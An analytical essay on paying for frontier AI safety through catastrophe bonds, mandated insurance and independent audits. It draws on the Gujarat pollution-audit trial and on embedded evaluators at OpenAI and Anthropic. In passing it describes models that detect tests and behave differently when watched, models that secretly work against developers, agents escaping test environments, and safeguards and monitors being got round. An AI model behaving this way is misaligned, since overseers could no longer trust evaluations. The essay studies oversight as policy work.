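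Reti and Weil would therefore adjust each developer's coupon using an independent safety index. Suppose a single developer sponsors the $400 million bond, and the safety measure cuts its yearly chance of triggering it from 3% to 1%. Its coupon falls from 18% to 6%, which saves it $48 million a year. The expected loss falls by only $8 million a year, but investors charge six times the expected loss to take on the risk. Over three years the developer saves $144 million, enough to justify a one-off cost of $100 million.

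A small bond could therefore encourage more care than its size suggests, but only if the index can distinguish a 3% risk from a 1% risk, which no one can do reliably today. Without a reliable index, the developer would also pay $72 million a year for cover worth $12 million on average. Few developers would volunteer for that, and Reti and Weil suggest regulators could require it. They estimate that the first bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million, and the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

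| | Price-Anderson layers | Trout's fee | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a disaster | The insurer, then every operator | The government | Investors |
| What sets the price | Premiums, then a bill after the accident | An expert survey and the computing used | Investors and a safety index |
| Main weakness | Careful operators share the bill for careless ones | Experts may not know about a developer's precautions | Raises little compared with a catastrophe |

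### Insurers instead of hired verifiers

Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would take the place of the independent verification organisations that developers would choose and pay. A verifier loses little if it approves a dangerous model, but an insurer would have to pay for the harm, and it could hire the same experts. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so officials wouldn't have to judge which models were safe.

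The requirement could also help with developers that can't pay for all the harm they cause, such as the earlier one with $3 billion in assets. Suppose the law made it carry another $2 billion of cover. The measure would then be worth $60 million to the developer for protecting its own $3 billion, plus $40 million for lowering its premium. The total of $100 million just equals the cost of the measure.

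But $2 billion is 40 times the largest specialist limit in the table above, and a legal duty to buy insurance doesn't create the capital to provide it. Developers might respond by setting up captives, insurance companies they own themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. Trout would bar developers from using captives to satisfy a mandate, because a captive would leave nobody outside the company with money at stake. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the developers own jointly and none of them controls.

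Weil also argues that competition would make insurers price accurately, because an insurer that charged too little would lose money on claims. That should hold for common losses. But if an insurer sold cover at half the right price against a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, it would win customers from more careful insurers.

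Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, since such a disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. But he argues that the precautions against extreme and ordinary risks are largely the same, and that the tighter containment that would have prevented the Hugging Face breach would also prevent something much worse. This is a fair point about agents that escape their test environments, but it doesn't apply to a safeguard whose only purpose is to stop a model from helping to make a weapon, because that safeguard would hardly reduce ordinary claims.

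### When payment would no longer matter

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), host Daniel Filan pointed out that nobody can sue after the end of the world. Insurance and bonds have the same problem.

Suppose an investor can buy either a catastrophe bond or a government bond, and there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone this year. If that happens, the investor loses everything whichever bond he owns, so he won't ask for a higher coupon on the catastrophe bond to cover this risk. A developer that removed the risk would therefore save nothing on the coupon. The coupon can reflect only disasters after which the investor would be alive and still care about the money.

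Reti and Weil say that their bonds would reduce even the risk of extinction. The bonds would do this to the extent that precautions against smaller disasters also help prevent extinction, but their price would not reflect the risk of extinction itself.

Trout's insurance programme would charge AI developers in advance for the risk of extinction, if the experts thought there was one. Trout accepts that even the government couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction. For this kind of risk, the programme is really a tax, and it depends entirely on the experts' estimates.

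### What claims could show

We should know within a few years whether insurers can price everyday AI losses. If clients who pay twice as much for the same cover later have about twice the losses, insurers can tell risky clients from safe ones. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. This would help insurers check their prices. The sceptics Schwarcz and Wolff also want standardised reporting.

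Showing that insurers reduce harm would take more work, because careful companies are more likely to meet an insurer's conditions. An insurer could test a new condition, such as having a person approve an AI agent's deletions, by imposing it on a random half of its clients at this renewal and on the rest at the next. If the first half lost less data between the two renewals, the condition probably worked.

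The most useful sign that insurers can price and reduce the risk from frontier developers would be an independent insurer selling them billions of dollars of cover, with a large discount for a safeguard it had inspected.

Claims records can't show whether insurers have priced catastrophic risk correctly, because decades could pass without a catastrophe even if prices were far too low. Several insurers could instead examine the same developer separately and each quote a price. If the quotes differed tenfold, at least some of the insurers would be guessing. Similar quotes would be more reassuring, unless the insurers had all relied on the same tests.

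## Can auditors be trusted when the developer pays?

Buyers, insurers and courts can reward a safer model only if someone they trust has examined it. At present the developer usually chooses the auditor, decides what it may see and sometimes pays it. The developer can rehire a lenient auditor and drop a strict one, so even an auditor that wants to be honest has a financial reason to be lenient.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A team that reviews its own work is the least independent. A second team under the same managers is slightly more independent, and a separate organisation that the audited company pays ranks above both. The most independent auditor is one that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, with a right of access it can enforce. The audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms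 today.

### How leniency wins repeat business

Suppose fixing a serious fault would delay a developer's new model and cost the developer $20 million. A strict auditor charges $500,000 and has a 50% chance of finding and reporting such a fault. A lenient one charges $400,000 and has a 10% chance. If the model has the fault, the developer's expected cost, including the audit fee, is $10.5 million with the strict auditor and $2.4 million with the lenient one. If the harm from the fault would fall on other people, the developer can expect to save $8.1 million by choosing the lenient auditor. The strict auditor then has to relax its standards or lose the business, and because its rivals face the same choice, competition makes the whole market more lenient.

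Customers can reverse this incentive if they know which auditor is strict. The developer would hire the strict auditor if its report brought more than $8.1 million in extra sales or insurance savings.

The threat of losing its licence or reputation can also keep an auditor honest. An auditor that reports a fault may lose that client, but it could lose all its clients if it hides the fault and the truth comes out.

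| Number of clients | Value of the business if it reports the fault | Value if it keeps quiet and nobody finds out | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $1 million | Never |
| 3 | $2 million | $3 million | 33% |
| 10 | $9 million | $10 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | $999 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |

An auditor with n equally valuable clients earns more by being honest once the chance that a dishonest report is exposed is above 1/n. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to audit, so the chance of exposure must be high before honesty is the more profitable choice.

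The arithmetic also wrongly treats an auditing firm as one person. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. But Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm, so Andersen as a whole had strong reason to be strict. The partners and the office that handled the account made the decisions, and Enron mattered far more to them than to the rest of the firm.

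### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

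*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system was largely corrupt. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

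1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of real measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

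The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at a sample of these plants.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of particles in boiler smoke that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |

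Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The new system greatly reduced this cheating but didn't end it.

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

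About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

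Plant operators had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. An honest audit of an AI developer would probably have less effect if nobody could act on it.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements.

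### Rating agencies and Underwriters Laboratories

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the credit-rating agencies to grade them, so sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports a warning from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, that AI audits could repeat the mistake of letting sellers pay for their own ratings.

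Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to biased credit ratings. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by sellers had more business at stake.

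But the agencies also made honest mistakes. Their models were based on data from years when house prices had rarely fallen across the whole United States at once, so even an analyst with no conflict of interest could have used them and been badly wrong.

Underwriters Laboratories also takes money from the companies whose products it tests, yet its mark on lamps and heaters has stayed trusted for more than a century. It started in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical goods would cause fires. It has thousands of clients, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Shops and building inspectors often insist on independently tested products, and the laboratory makes unannounced visits to factories to check that they still make what it tested. Brundage and colleagues conclude that companies will choose to pay for certification if people avoid products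 without it.

Its long survival is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, since wiring codes and better designs also made electrical goods safer. Still, it suggests that auditors can sometimes be trusted when the company they audit pays them. The market for chatbots and agents that thousands of businesses deploy could come to resemble the market for lamps. Frontier developers are more like the banks that sold mortgage securities, because there are few of them and each is a valuable client.

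### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much it can rule out. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
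| 2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of training logs, and staff across several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, records and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

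They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if large investments began soon.

From the third level up, the paper requires the money to come from somebody other than the developer. The audits it recommends for now fall below that level, so they would leave the conflict of interest in place, though the paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 in research on other ways to pay. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they would gain from more demand for audits, but several of those organisations would have to give up money from clients under its stricter rules.

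The small number of developers makes ordinary independence rules hard to follow. Financial auditors often have to treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

### Access as a form of payment

An auditor that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

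METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Those ties are a reason for disclosure, but METR's dependence on developers for access is probably the more serious conflict of interest.

A developer can set the terms on which auditors work and report. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators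 couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They were still able to publish that they had found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

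### Evaluators who work inside the developer

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, so the evaluators could watch models during training and talk to the people making decisions.

Anthropic's first partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. The American Conservative wrongly reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over that period. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so some of Anthropic's investment may well go to Accenture. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer that governments or a pooled fund pay, and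 it is discussing a similar pilot that METR itself would fund.

Even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, but Faculty, the Accenture business doing the evaluations, would depend on the contract much more, as Andersen's partners depended on Enron. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) adds that Accenture has been helping clients adopt Claude since 2025. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt another part of Accenture's business. This kind of conflict is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting.

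On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly acting as a consultant.

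Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. It can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions, which is better than the terms METR and Redwood had in the summer.

OpenAI still controls much of Apollo's access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. That seems right, since an employee who noticed something odd in another project could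 usually ask about it.

Working side by side could also make evaluators sympathetic to the people they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, which is encouraging, but they visited each plant for only about three days a year.

### What state law adds

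California's AB 1405 bars conflicts of interest and makes people who move from a developer to an auditor wait a year before they audit anything they were responsible for. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move from an auditor to a developer, since an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer might avoid offending it.

According to Mondaq, each report must also describe the audit's limitations and say whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the state can refer an auditor that breaks the rules to the attorney general. But the law lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat also had strict rules, but they had little effect while plants controlled the auditors' income.

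Audits remain voluntary in California, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual duty would stop a developer from skipping the audit in a year when it had something to hide, but a developer allowed to select its own auditor could still choose a lenient one.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an audit exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are just for show. Gujarat offers some support for both views. Its compulsory audits were nearly useless at first but improved once auditors had a reason to tell the truth.

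### When an honest auditor is wrong

The Gujarat engineers could check an auditor by taking another reading at the same chimney. Nobody has an equally reliable instrument for AI. An auditor may test a model carefully and report every result truthfully, yet the results may not predict how the model behaves in use, especially if the model can detect tests and behaves differently during them.

Gujarat had a similar problem. Plants knew the dates of their audits, so they could run their pollution-control equipment on those days and turn it off afterwards. Surprise visits addressed this. For AI, an auditor could examine records of ordinary use, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested, but some dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in them.

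An honest, accurate audit of a company's public model could also give people false reassurance if the company were running a riskier version internally.

Repeating an audit helps less if both auditors have the same blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* considers one AI system that audits another. If the first misses a fault with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

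chance that both miss it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% do, and if it is 1, the second audit adds nothing. Two auditing systems built on the same model are likely to have correlated misses, even if the companies that run them are independent.

This also limits what better incentives can achieve. Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because it had a second measurement to check theirs against. An AI regulator could pay auditors for finding faults that officials had planted, but for most real dangers it would have nothing to check their reports against. Changing who pays would still be worthwhile, because an auditor that doesn't have to please a client has more reason to admit that its tests are weak.

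### Other ways to choose and pay

Every developer could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $6.8 million a year, roughly the price of the more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Deciding who runs the fund would be harder than paying for it, since developers that controlled it together could choose lenient auditors.

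If auditors were assigned at random, they couldn't win business by being lenient. But very few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist evaluators and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff doing it. Apollo had about 15 to 20, so its six-person team at OpenAI would have been around a third of the organisation. Random assignment might also send a biosecurity expert to test whether a model is deceptive. A regulator could draw from a shortlist of qualified auditors for each subject, but if a list had only two names, a developer could guess fairly well which auditors to win over. Developers also worry that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, and may be less willing to open their files to someone they didn't choose.

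A government institute can audit developers without needing their fees, but it may lack power over them. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI had no duty to wait for the institute's approval. Legislators could give such an institute a right of access and the power to delay a release, though it would still have to compete with developers for staff.

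**Insurer-appointed auditors.** Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would choose the auditors and pay for the auditors' mistakes. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of its own losses, but these may be capped far below the total harm. It also has little reason to publish its auditor's findings, so customers and rival insurers might learn nothing.

Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to publish their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This would expose a careless audit even if the developer had paid for it. But a full report could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and a developer worried about bad headlines could be less candid with its auditor. Publishing a summary and giving the full report to a regulator avoids some of these problems, provided the regulator has staff who can understand the report.

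Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, is sceptical of the whole approach. He likens developer-paid verifiers to the rating agencies, and argues that a verifier needs the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, which would leave the state as involved as before, with an extra layer of companies in between. His objection applies to any of these remedies that rely on legal powers. The Gujarat system also needed a regulator that could shut off a plant's electricity, and the private auditors were useful because they gave that regulator better information.

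### Trials that could settle it

Researchers could run a version of the Gujarat trial on businesses that deploy AI. They might take 400 companies that use AI customer-service agents and divide them at random into four groups of 100.

| | Company pays the auditor | Central fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses the auditor | 100 companies | 100 companies |
| Researchers assign the auditor | 100 companies | 100 companies |

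The researchers would plant the same faults in each company's test system and count how many the auditors reported. The comparison would separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying it, which the Indian trial couldn't do. Following the companies for another year would show whether better audits led to fewer accidents.

There are too few frontier developers for such a trial. Instead, two auditors could examine the same model without talking to each other, one chosen by the developer and the other by a regulator. Both would file their full findings with the regulator before the developer saw them. If the developer's auditor regularly found faults and left them out of its public report, the problem would be dishonesty. If both auditors missed faults planted to test them, or passed models that later caused accidents of the kind they had tested for, changing how they are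 paid would do little good until they had better tests.
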